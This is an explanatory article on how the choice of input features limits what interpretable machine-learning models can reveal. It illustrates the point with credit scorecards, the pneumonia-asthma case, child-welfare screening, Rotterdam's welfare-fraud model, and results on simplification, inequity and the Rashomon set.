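# How the choice of input features limits what an interpretable model can reveal

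## What a feature vocabulary is, and why a readable model depends on it

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and estimates something not yet known, such as whether the applicant will repay. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to records of past cases with known outcomes. Each fact enters as a *feature*, an input variable in the form the model receives after any cleaning, grouping or calculation. For instance, a lender may record a date of birth but give the model an age band. The set of features that a model may use is its *feature vocabulary*.

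An *interpretable model* is a model whose full calculation a person can follow directly, with no separate explanation method. Many models perform too many calculations for anyone to follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions wherever possible, partly because people can find the errors in them. For data in tables, they assume that each column already means something on its own, as age, sex or number of past strokes does.

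Much depends on that assumption, because somebody chose the columns. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, place this choice in the modelling stage, when a practitioner cleans the data, extracts features, and then selects and fits a model. The model's vocabulary is therefore set before there is a model to read.

### Three kinds of readable model

A *scorecard* assigns points to each feature's value and adds them up. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index reaches 40, and minus 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A man of 65 with an index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 6 and screens positive, while a woman with the same values scores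 0 and does not.

A *decision tree* is a branching series of conditions that ends in a prediction. A very small tree for loans might begin with the condition "more than two late payments in the past year". If that is true, the tree predicts default. If it is false, the next condition is "income below £20,000", and each answer leads to its own prediction. The path a case takes through the tree fully explains its prediction.

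An *additive model* adds up one readable curve or score per feature. With features z₁ to zₚ, its total is

β₀ + s₁(z₁) + s₂(z₂) + … + sₚ(zₚ),

where β₀ is a starting value and each s is a curve that anyone can plot. A further formula may convert the total into a probability. In a diabetes model that Rudin and colleagues show, one curve gives the contribution of a patient's blood glucose two hours into a glucose test. To work out a prediction by hand, a person finds the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights. If the curves are flights of steps with a few whole-number heights, the additive model is a scorecard.

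### The model as f(φ(x))

Let x be the raw case, meaning everything anyone could have recorded about the applicant. Let φ (phi) be all the steps that turn x into feature values, including decisions about what to collect, discard, average or merge. Let f be the readable part, meaning the points table, tree or curves. The model's output is f(φ(x)).

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes feature engineering as a mapping from the original inputs to a new representation. That mapping starts from the columns of a dataset, but φ starts earlier here, because a fact that nobody recorded is as absent from the model as one that somebody deleted. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, has a similar idea called state abstraction, a rule that treats several situations an agent can face as the same.

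If two cases a and b have the same features, so that φ(a) = φ(b), then any model f gives them the same output, f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)). And because f is written only in terms of features, someone who reads all of it will find no mention of anything φ dropped.

A hypothetical lender uses a scorecard that gives applicants 20 points for an income of at least £30,000, 30 points for no more than one late payment in the past two years, and 10 points for at least three years at the same address. It approves anyone who scores at least 40. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, differ in only one respect.

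| | Ana | Ben | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £34,000 | £34,000 | 20 |
| Late payments in past two years | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Years at current address | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Late payments all fell during a hospital stay | Yes | No | Not a feature |
| Total | | | 30 |

The lender declines both. It can tell Ana that her late payments took 30 points off her score, which accurately and fully explains the calculation. But nobody could learn from the card whether a hospital stay affects repayment.

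Suppose a past hospital stay helps predict whether an applicant will repay, but the features don't record it. Of 100 past applicants with the same feature values, 20 had been in hospital and 90% of them repaid, while 60% of the other 80 repaid. That makes 18 + 48 = 66 repayments, so the best estimate from the features is 66%. This is right for the group as a whole, but too low for the people who had been in hospital and too high for everyone else. More data of the same kind or a more complicated model f can't separate the two groups, because f must give all 100 applicants the same estimate unless the feature map φ changes.

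Emergency departments use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a widely used scorecard, to judge the risk to patients with bleeding in the gut. Its nine inputs include blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) used the records of 3,617 patients to form 1,000 pairs with identical values on all nine inputs. In 44 of the pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The doctors had admitted that patient in 42 of the 44 pairs. A model with only those nine features cannot distinguish between the patients in a pair, however complex it is.

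Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been the right decision for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors' decisions, and would have missed only slightly more of the serious cases. Yet the study shows that the doctors used information outside the nine features, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a vocabulary is complete. The study doesn't identify that information, and blood thinners are only a likely candidate. Admission also makes an urgent hospital procedure more likely, which could make the doctors' decisions look better than they were. Alur and colleagues answer that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that they counted patients who were sent home and came back.

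The form of f adds its own limit. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define a group of cases S as indistinguishable to a class of models if |Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every f in the class, where X is the features, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Within such a group, no model's output has more than a faint linear relation to the outcome. Cases can be indistinguishable in this sense even if their feature values differ. The smaller the class of models, the more groups meet the condition, and readable models form a small class. Suppose late payments predict default only among people with short credit histories. An additive model with one curve for late payments and one for length of history cannot express that. The usual fix is to add an *engineered feature* to φ that counts late payments only for people with short histories.

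Large opaque models benefit less and less from engineered features. Wu and colleagues tried 26 ways of reworking the inputs to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables of data. On eight small classification datasets, the median gain from the best reworking fell from 1.21 to 0.25 points of F1, a measure of accuracy, between the first and third versions of one such model. This weakens the case for engineering features to improve accuracy, but someone building a scorecard still has to express the structure in features a person can read. The result also doesn't apply to facts that nobody recorded, because all 26 methods reworked information already in the data.

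### Readable parts need readable inputs

Besides losing information, φ can keep it in a form that people can't read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings of a transparent model. One is that a person can work through the whole model at once. Another, *decomposability*, is that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A tree passes this test if its conditions are like "diastolic blood pressure over 150". If a condition were instead "component 3 over 0.8", where component 3 is a weighted mixture of forty measurements, the tree would have the same shape and size but its reader would learn almost nothing. Lipton notes that decomposability therefore rules out some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats the requirement, and *Interpretable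 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's categories.

A model can also be hard to interpret when its features are written in ordinary language. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022), which classifies the properties that make a feature usable, argues that "ML models are only as interpretable as their features". One of its cases is a model that helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds, but it has more than 400 features. In user studies, most of the staff's confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the style of explanation. People had written those features by hand in ordinary language, but the wording could still be confusing, as in "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

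Lipton also warns about features that everyone understands. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. This is likely because frail people are both more often vaccinated and more often ill. If frailty is missing from the vocabulary, the weight on vaccination absorbs part of its effect, and vaccination can appear to raise the risk. Although the word "vaccinated" is clear in both models, the meaning of its weight depends on which other features are present, and someone who sees only the model may not think to ask about missing features.

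### Protected attributes and proxies

People sometimes leave a fact out of φ on purpose, as with a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that the law forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions. For credit in the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lists these in *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose*, the opening section of Regulation B. They are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. The rule applies to credit scoring systems as well as to human judgement.

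Nobody could tell from the features on the lender's card that Ana had been in hospital and Ben had not, because their late payments look the same. Race is often easier to infer from the other features. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries much of the same information, so race can affect the output through the postcode even when race is not one of the model's features. A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that tracks a protected attribute and also influences the model's output.

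The two halves of that definition correspond to what Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls capacity and use. Capacity is how accurately the feature can recreate the attribute. Use means that the feature's value helps cause the output. Writers disagree about how much to require, and Tschantz concludes that there is no one clear definition. There is good reason to require both halves, because weak correlations are so common that calling every correlated feature a proxy, as some writers do, would include a large share of ordinary features. Combinations of features are harder to spot as proxies than single features, since each member may seem harmless alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of a combination that can reveal gender.

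Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use toy decision trees to show why reading a model does not settle whether it uses a stand-in for race. In their example, two zip codes have mostly white residents and two have mostly black residents. One bank lends only in the two mostly white zip codes, and another lends in one of each. Each bank's tree is a single condition that lists two zip codes, which is as readable as a tree can be. Only the first bank is using zip code as a stand-in for race, but a person can't tell this without knowing who lives in each zip code, and neither tree contains that information.

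### Three separate worries

A feature vocabulary can cause three kinds of problems, and a model can have a severe problem of one kind but none of another.

A feature can carry an assumption that its name does not reveal. Lipton describes credit scores whose features include a borrower's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve that ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not change their ability to repay. A reader can see how many points the ratio is worth, but studying the points cannot test the assumption, built into φ, that the ratio measures financial strain.

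A feature can be a proxy even when the data contain no mistake. A lender may record a postcode correctly and label it clearly, and the postcode may help to predict repayment, but it can still stand in for race. Better definitions and cleaner data do not solve this problem. Detecting it requires information about protected groups, which the model's vocabulary usually excludes.

Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". That decision goes wrong when someone who has followed all of f believes they have understood the case. The child-welfare staff at least knew they were confused, but nothing on Ana's scorecard is confusing, so a loan officer who can recite it may never wonder what happened during those three months. Finding out whether people notice what is missing requires studying people, not just inspecting the model.

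## Choosing candidate features and finding the assumptions in them

Building a feature vocabulary starts with a list of candidates. A hospital or lender usually takes the columns its records already contain and adds engineered features, such as a count of past events or an average over time. Dropping or redefining a feature is easy at this stage because nobody has fitted a model yet. A feature that suits the person fitting the model often doesn't suit the person who will read the model, and one that suits both may still mislead because of where it came from.

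### What different people need from a feature

Zytek and colleagues looked for definitions of an interpretable feature in 106 research papers that used the phrase or a close equivalent. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one paper measured interpretability by testing users. The team's taxonomy, which draws on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring, replaces the single word "interpretable" with ten properties.

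| Property | What it requires | Example | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Model builders |
| Model-compatible | Has a format the model accepts | "Colour is blue: true" | Model builders |
| Model-ready | Has the final format used in training | Horsepower on a standard scale | Model builders |
| Readable | Uses only words and codes the user knows | "Age", unlike "x12" | Decision makers |
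| Human-worded | Uses the user's most natural wording | "Gender: male", unlike "gender is male: true" | Decision makers |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the user can reason about | Age, unlike the logarithm of humidity | Decision makers |
| Meaningful | Gives the user reason to expect a link with the outcome | Horsepower, unlike colour | Both |
| Abstract concept | Combines several measurements into one familiar idea | A student's "participation" | Both |
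| Trackable | Lets the user trace the value to raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the full trace | Both |
| Simulatable | Lets the user recompute the value | "Total miles travelled per year" | Both |

The two groups' needs conflict because builders often have to transform features before fitting a model. Many models accept only numbers, so a builder turns a category with four values into four true-or-false columns (one-hot encoding). Many also can't handle missing values, so the builder fills them in with estimates (imputation). Some work better when all features share a scale, so the builder subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. In a forestry dataset that Zytek and colleagues use as an example, this turns an elevation of 3,179 metres into 0.784.

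Preprocessing makes features easier to use in a model but harder for a reader to understand. One-hot encoding produces unnatural wording, imputation hides which values were recorded, and rescaling removes the units. A scorecard or small tree can avoid some of these problems because its bins and conditions can stay in units such as metres or years.

Decision makers also disagree about how far to summarize the data. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted the original heart-rate signal rather than a summary of it, and security analysts likewise preferred the raw network logs. But *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that education specialists preferred a single feature called "participation" to separate counts of forum posts and other activity. A builder therefore has to ask the intended users which they need, since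 the same kind of summary can help one profession and hinder another.

Abstract concepts can hide what information a model uses. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, a developer includes race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors" for a model that predicts reoffending. The new name is easy to understand, but it hides the model's use of race, which is what most needs checking.

### What the child-welfare screeners found confusing

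The fullest evidence on how decision makers react to features comes from the child-welfare project. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county, where a team of screeners has five to ten minutes for each report of possible abuse. The project's model is linear and was fitted with lasso, a method that pushes many weights to zero. It uses 461 features to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, then converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

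Thirteen screeners then tried a display that listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. They rated the list helpful in 91.8% of 73 case analyses, far more often than any other display, but found much of it confusing. It showed hundreds of features, many with almost no weight. The child's age appeared once as a number and again as a set of true-or-false age bands, so one version of age could matter a lot while another seemed not to matter. The team fixed this by merging the true-or-false columns and adding up their contributions, which leaves a linear model's total unchanged.

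Other confusing results had less to do with wording. For a linear model, a feature's contribution in a display like this is roughly

w × (x − average x),

where w is the feature's weight and x is the child's value. Suppose each past referral to child protection adds 0.3 to the risk total and the average child in the data has four referrals. A child with two gets 0.3 × (2 − 4) = −0.6, so the display lists two earlier reports of possible abuse as a protective factor. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the child with other children whom someone has reported, and a screener may be thinking of children in general.

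One screener noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the score, and called this something "I can't imagine is protective". Others could not see why food aid should matter. These features were readable and understandable, but they weren't meaningful to the people using them. Three screeners also said they had little trust in a score because the model had not considered an important fact. They could notice the omission because they had a written description of the case beside the score.

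To protect families' privacy, the researchers generated artificial feature values, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the screeners' choices. The study therefore shows what people found helpful or confusing, but not whether clearer features led them to better decisions.

The team also retrained the model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability. Zytek told Zewe that the loss of performance was "almost negligible", but gave no figure. Even a tiny average loss could matter if it fell mainly on rare, severe cases. MIT's lecture notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* give a second example. Two models of Californian house prices, one using automatically engineered features and the other using the dataset's original columns, each explained about 85% of the variation. Two examples can't establish a general rule, and Zytek (2025) warns in *Systems for Usable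 Machine Learning* that keeping only features that people already find meaningful can stop a model from finding real patterns that nobody expected.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A missing date of birth reflects record-keeping as much as it reflects the parent, because it depends on whether someone asked for the date and wrote it down. Many other features also reflect what people did, as do the outcomes a model learns to predict. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

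In the 1990s, researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system, which learned if-then rules from past records, produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

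In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma. With ordinary care, 20% of the asthmatic patients and 12% of the others would die. The hospital gives all the asthmatic patients intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 8%. Its records therefore contain 8 deaths among the 100 asthmatic patients and 108 among the other 900. A model fitted to these records correctly learns a risk of 8% with asthma and 12% without.

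The model has estimated

P(death | asthma, intensive care),

but someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs

P(death | asthma, ordinary care).

The first is 8% and the second is 20%. More records from the same hospital would only make the 8% more precise. Adding a feature for the type of care wouldn't reveal the 20% either, because no asthmatic patient in these records received ordinary care. That figure has to come from medical knowledge or from a hospital that gives some asthmatic patients ordinary care.

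Suppose the builder had left asthma off the list of candidates. If no other feature tracks asthma, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same estimated risk of death, 11.6% (116 deaths). That still badly understates an asthmatic patient's risk under ordinary care, but nothing in the model would look wrong, because the pattern is visible only when asthma is a feature of its own. If another feature did track asthma, such as wheezing, it would take on part of asthma's misleading association with lower risk, and a doctor might find this less surprising.

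When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia records, its asthma term showed the same pattern. Because the model's terms are separate, an expert can remove or redraw the asthma term without refitting the rest. Including a suspicious feature while examining a model is therefore safer than deleting it beforehand, even if the final model won't use it. But the method depends on the reader's knowledge. A doctor immediately recognised the asthma rule as wrong, while a similar effect in a less familiar condition could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

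### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The pneumonia records distorted the meaning of a straightforward medical fact, whereas many of the features in Rotterdam's welfare model were themselves decisions or opinions of officials. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in a typical year. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version.

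The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds together decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. It had 500 trees with up to nine conditions each. A person could follow any one tree, but not the combined effect of all 500, so the model was not interpretable. Amsterdam later tried a readable model, Smart Check, for a similar task.

Rotterdam's model had 315 features. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) counts 54 that came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, including whether a person seemed able to influence others. The system also converted the field for caseworkers' general comments to 1 if it contained any comment and 0 if it was blank, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the scoring system would use their notes.

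As with Ana and Ben, no model could have separated two people who differed only in these opposite comments. A scorecard would have shown how many points a comment was worth, but not whether it was praise or criticism.

Other features recorded official decisions. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of them with the city's measure of importance, on which age scores 100. The number of days since the city had told a person to learn Dutch scores 15.15, and the number of days it had excused a person from job-seeking on medical grounds scores 13.82. These scores measure how much the model relied on a feature, but don't show whether the feature raised or lowered anyone's risk. The features didn't include how much welfare a person had received or whether that person met the conditions for receiving it, although those facts bear directly on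 whether a payment was lawful.

Because nobody could read the model directly, finding out what it did required experiments. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model file and its code. They also had the training data, which the city had disclosed by mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes how the team made two copies of the data and changed one characteristic, for example making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above the cut-off for the top 10%. This tests whether

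P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c),

where C stands for all the other features.

With everything else the same, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the cut-off. The gap in average score was about 0.02 in this test but only 0.01 between the real women and men in the data, so differences in other features had partly hidden the effect of gender. For parents, other features widened the difference instead. The model flagged parents as high-risk at almost 1.7 times the overall rate, but when the team gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from features that go along with parenthood, such as relationship history.

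Around 20 features concerned language. When the team changed them together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. More than half of Rotterdam's residents are first- or second-generation migrants, so language can be a proxy for ethnicity, and the city later agreed that this made the features unacceptable. It also pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have poor literacy. Another feature stored each person's language as a number. About half the people had the value 0, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

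Age was the most important feature, and the model gave young people higher scores. The training data came from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some after anonymous tips and some in campaigns aimed at particular groups. Only 52 of them were under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of people whom the city picked at random. The records also did not distinguish honest mistakes on forms from deliberate fraud.

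The experiments show how the model responded to each feature, but they can't show whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of individual investigations. Some of the altered records may also describe unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a very young child. Lighthouse Reports got mostly similar results from a second, artificial dataset. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Its internal evaluation had also found that the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

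### Questions to ask of each candidate

Subject experts can prevent some of these problems if they help choose the features early. According to lecture notes from MIT, features with a known connection to the outcome make a model less likely to pick up spurious patterns, which hold in the training data by accident and fail elsewhere. A welfare expert, for example, would probably have questioned the feature in Rotterdam's data that recorded whether someone played sports. However, the notes support this claim with citations and don't test it, and the cases here suggest that checking features for relevance is not enough. Asthma is clearly relevant to pneumonia, and age may well be relevant to mistakes on welfare forms. Both would have passed an expert's check for relevance, but both produced misleading patterns because of how people had treated patients or selected cases for investigation.

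An expert therefore needs to consider a feature's history as well as its relevance. For each candidate, a builder can ask who recorded it and why, what a missing value means, and which past decision it reflects. The table gives likely answers for four of the features above.

| Candidate | Who recorded it, and why | What a blank or zero may mean | Past decision involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | A clinician, to guide treatment | No asthma, or nobody asked | Doctors' choice of intensive care, which changed the outcome |
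| Number of past child-welfare referrals | Hotline staff, to log reports from teachers and others | No abuse, or nobody reported it | Someone's choice to report the family |
| Caseworker left a comment | A caseworker, to help manage the case | Nothing to note, or no time to write | The caseworker's choice to comment |
| Days excused from job-seeking on medical grounds | Welfare staff, to apply the job-seeking rules | Good health, or no exemption despite illness | An official's choice to grant the exemption |

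Asking who recorded a feature can reveal that different people used different standards. If one caseworker comments on everyone and another only on difficult cases, the feature partly measures which caseworker a person was assigned. The purpose of the record also matters, because people record information as carefully as their immediate task requires. A note detailed enough to prepare for a job-seeker's next appointment may be too vague to justify a fraud investigation.

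Developers also have to decide how to represent missing values. If a lender replaces missing incomes with the average, an applicant who declined to answer looks the same as one who earns that amount. The usual remedy is to add a feature that marks the value as missing, as the satellite operators who worked with Zytek requested. Someone must still find out why the value is missing. The child-welfare model had a feature for missing dates of birth, but its weight only puzzled the screeners.

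Past decisions are the hardest to deal with, because removing every trace of them would leave very few features. Even a count of late payments depends on when a lender chose to record a payment as late. The builder has to judge whether a past decision would distort the model's predictions in its new use. Past decisions can also stay on a person's record indefinitely. A child-welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, drew on criminal-justice and behavioural-health records. The ACLU objected in *The Devil is in the Details* that some of the model's features were things families could never change.

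Builders can ask all these questions before they have a model to test. Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have found its model's biases this way, by studying the list of features alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. They argued this after journalists had shown which groups the model flagged, so it is hard to know how much they would have spotted in advance. But nobody needed an experiment to notice that the comment field did not reflect what the comments said, or that half the people had a language code the city could not explain.

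## Deciding how few features to keep

Questioning each candidate feature's history shortens the list, but the resulting model is usually still too long to read. The child-welfare model had 461 features, while the sleep-apnoea scorecard has five lines. To make a model as short as the scorecard, a builder has to drop features that have nothing wrong with them.

Models with fewer features are easier for people to follow, and every extra feature costs money to collect and may contain mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs, and Rudin and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that typing errors in those inputs affect the results. They add that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a tiny decision tree with a couple of features. A model with many features can also overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in past cases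 and then predicts new cases worse than a shorter model would.

When a model drops features, people who differ only in those features get the same output. This hurts anyone who was better than average on the dropped features, and some groups may have fewer other ways to show their strengths.

### What simplification does to a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, analyse this cost mathematically. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant with features x has a true value v(x), such as a chance of repaying a loan. Group membership makes no difference to v once the features are known, but good features are rarer in group D. More exactly, if v(x) > v(x′), then

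μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D),

where μ(x, A) is the share of the population that is in group A and has features x. The better the features, the higher the ratio of A members to D members who have them. The model also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups and that no two averages are equal by coincidence.

A simplification sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. It is simple if it meets two conditions. Each cell must fix the values of some features and ignore the rest, as the leaves of a small decision tree do, and at least one cell must contain applicants with different true values. The decision-maker approves applicants from the highest-valued cell down, choosing at random within the last cell needed. *Efficiency*, which measures accuracy here, is the average true value of the approved applicants. *Equity* is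 the share of approved applicants from group D.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and two features.

| Steady income | Clean payment record | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D | Ratio of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 500 | 100 | 5.00 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 200 | 300 | 0.67 |
| No | No | 20% | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

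The lender drops the payment record to keep its rule short. The 1,000 applicants with a steady income, 300 of whom are in group D, now form one cell with an average of 78%. The other 1,000 form a second cell with an average of 30%.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan first show that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and at least as equitable however many people the decision-maker approves, and strictly better on both for some number of approvals. In this example, the lender can take the 100 members of group D who have both good features out of the first cell and rank them at the top. Under the income-only rule, a lender with money for 550 loans lends to 165 members of group D and can expect 429 repayments. Under the revised rule, it lends to 200 members of the group and can expect 435 repayments.

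If the lender instead restored the dropped feature and ranked people by both features, it could expect 540 repayments from its 600 loans rather than 468, but only 100 of the loans would go to group D rather than 180. The revised rule did better on both counts because it used group membership, and the proof also works by moving people out of their cells according to their group. A US lender could not normally do this if the groups were men and women, because Regulation B prohibits sex discrimination in lending. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may instead reflect something like geographic disadvantage, which selection schemes often take into account, and that working out what is lost under a ban requires analysing rules without the ban.

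The second result is that, under the same conditions, taking any simplified rule that ignores group membership and splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. A lender that knows both features gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay in either group. If the lender drops the payment record, group membership helps predict repayment. Among applicants with a steady income, 500 of the 700 in group A also have a clean record, compared with 100 of the 300 in group D, so 81% of group A's steady earners repay, compared with 70% of group D's. With 700 loans to make, the income-only rule produces an expected 546 repayments and gives 210 loans to members of group D. Ranking group A's steady earners first raises the expected repayments to 570, but nobody in group D gets a loan.

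Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on job applications. After some places barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks widened, perhaps because employers began using race to guess which applicants had a record.

Limiting the number of features can even make group membership a better choice than a feature that helps determine the outcome. Suppose applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three features, and each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others. The groups are the same size, and the decision-maker will approve half of all applicants after checking one fact about each. If the decision-maker checks one of the three features, 91.0% of the people approved are qualified, compared with 97.2% if the decision-maker checks group membership. An automatic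 search for the most predictive single feature would therefore pick group membership, or a close proxy if group membership is not among the available features.

Both results require the strong form of disadvantage; a lower average in group D is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the average true value is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D, but among people with the same value of the first feature, group D has the higher average. Adding group membership to a rule based on that feature then helps group D and raises efficiency.

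The results also don't cover most scorecards, because a scorecard's total need not match the average true value of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave the question open for such linear rules.

### When features overlap

So far each feature has carried information of its own. Real features often overlap, and then it is unclear which to drop. Suppose a lender buys counts of late payments from two credit agencies whose records almost always agree. It wants to take off 10 points per late payment. If both agencies report n late payments, these three scorecards give the same result:

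−5n − 5n = −10n + 0n = −15n + 5n = −10n.

The first card splits the weight between the two agencies' counts of late payments. The second puts all the weight on the first agency's count, and a method that favours short models would choose this card. On the third, late payments reported by the second agency seem to be a good sign. Past cases give little basis for choosing among the cards, because the cards disagree only about the few people whose records differ between the agencies. The choice matters for those people, since an applicant whose late payments appear only in the second agency's records loses no points for them on the second card.

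In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to ten datasets with several methods to study how the fitting method affects which features a model relies on. One method, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small trees and updates the features in turn, which tends to spread credit across overlapping features. The team also made a greedy version that always updates whichever feature reduces the error most, which can assign nearly all the credit to a strong feature and little to weaker ones that overlap with it.

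One dataset had six features, including race, for predicting whether 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend. The standard and greedy models ranked people by risk almost equally well. Their AUCs, the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not, were 74.3% and 74.5%. Yet the standard model's curve for race showed a clear effect, while the greedy model's showed almost none. Someone who saw only the greedy model might conclude that race made no difference in these data, even though other features could have absorbed its effect.

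The greedy version also tended to do worse for small groups. On census data from 32,561 Americans, used to predict high incomes, its prediction loss was 5.3% higher overall but 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". Deleting race from the standard model raised the loss by only 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for 311 Native Americans. In the Florida data, the loss was higher for Asian defendants and lower for Native Americans, but those groups had only 31 and 11 people. For finding bias in data, Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread credit across many features. A builder could follow this advice while examining the candidates and still use a model with fewer features for decisions.

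### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described the existence of many different but similarly accurate models in 2001, and called it the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The *Rashomon set* contains every model h of a given kind for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where L is the average loss on the data, h* is the best model of that kind, and ε is the extra loss the builder will accept.

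*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending. The credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset for predicting who would default from 23 features of people's credit histories. The table compares three models of these data. Its last three columns show the factor by which a model's loss grew when the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the applicants, so 1.00 means the model did not rely on that feature.

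| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit enquiries in past six months | Share of revolving credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Shuffling can mislead when features overlap, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Even so, a person who read only the logistic regression would think credit use was the main sign of risk, although the additive model was at least as accurate without using it.

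The models can also disagree about individuals. If the best model is wrong about 10% of people, an equally accurate one could be wrong about a completely different 10%, and the two would then disagree about 20%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) develops a measure of how stable predictions of reoffending are across such models. Breiman's remedy was to combine many good models into one. But, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out, there may be many equally good combinations too, and a combination is usually harder to interpret.

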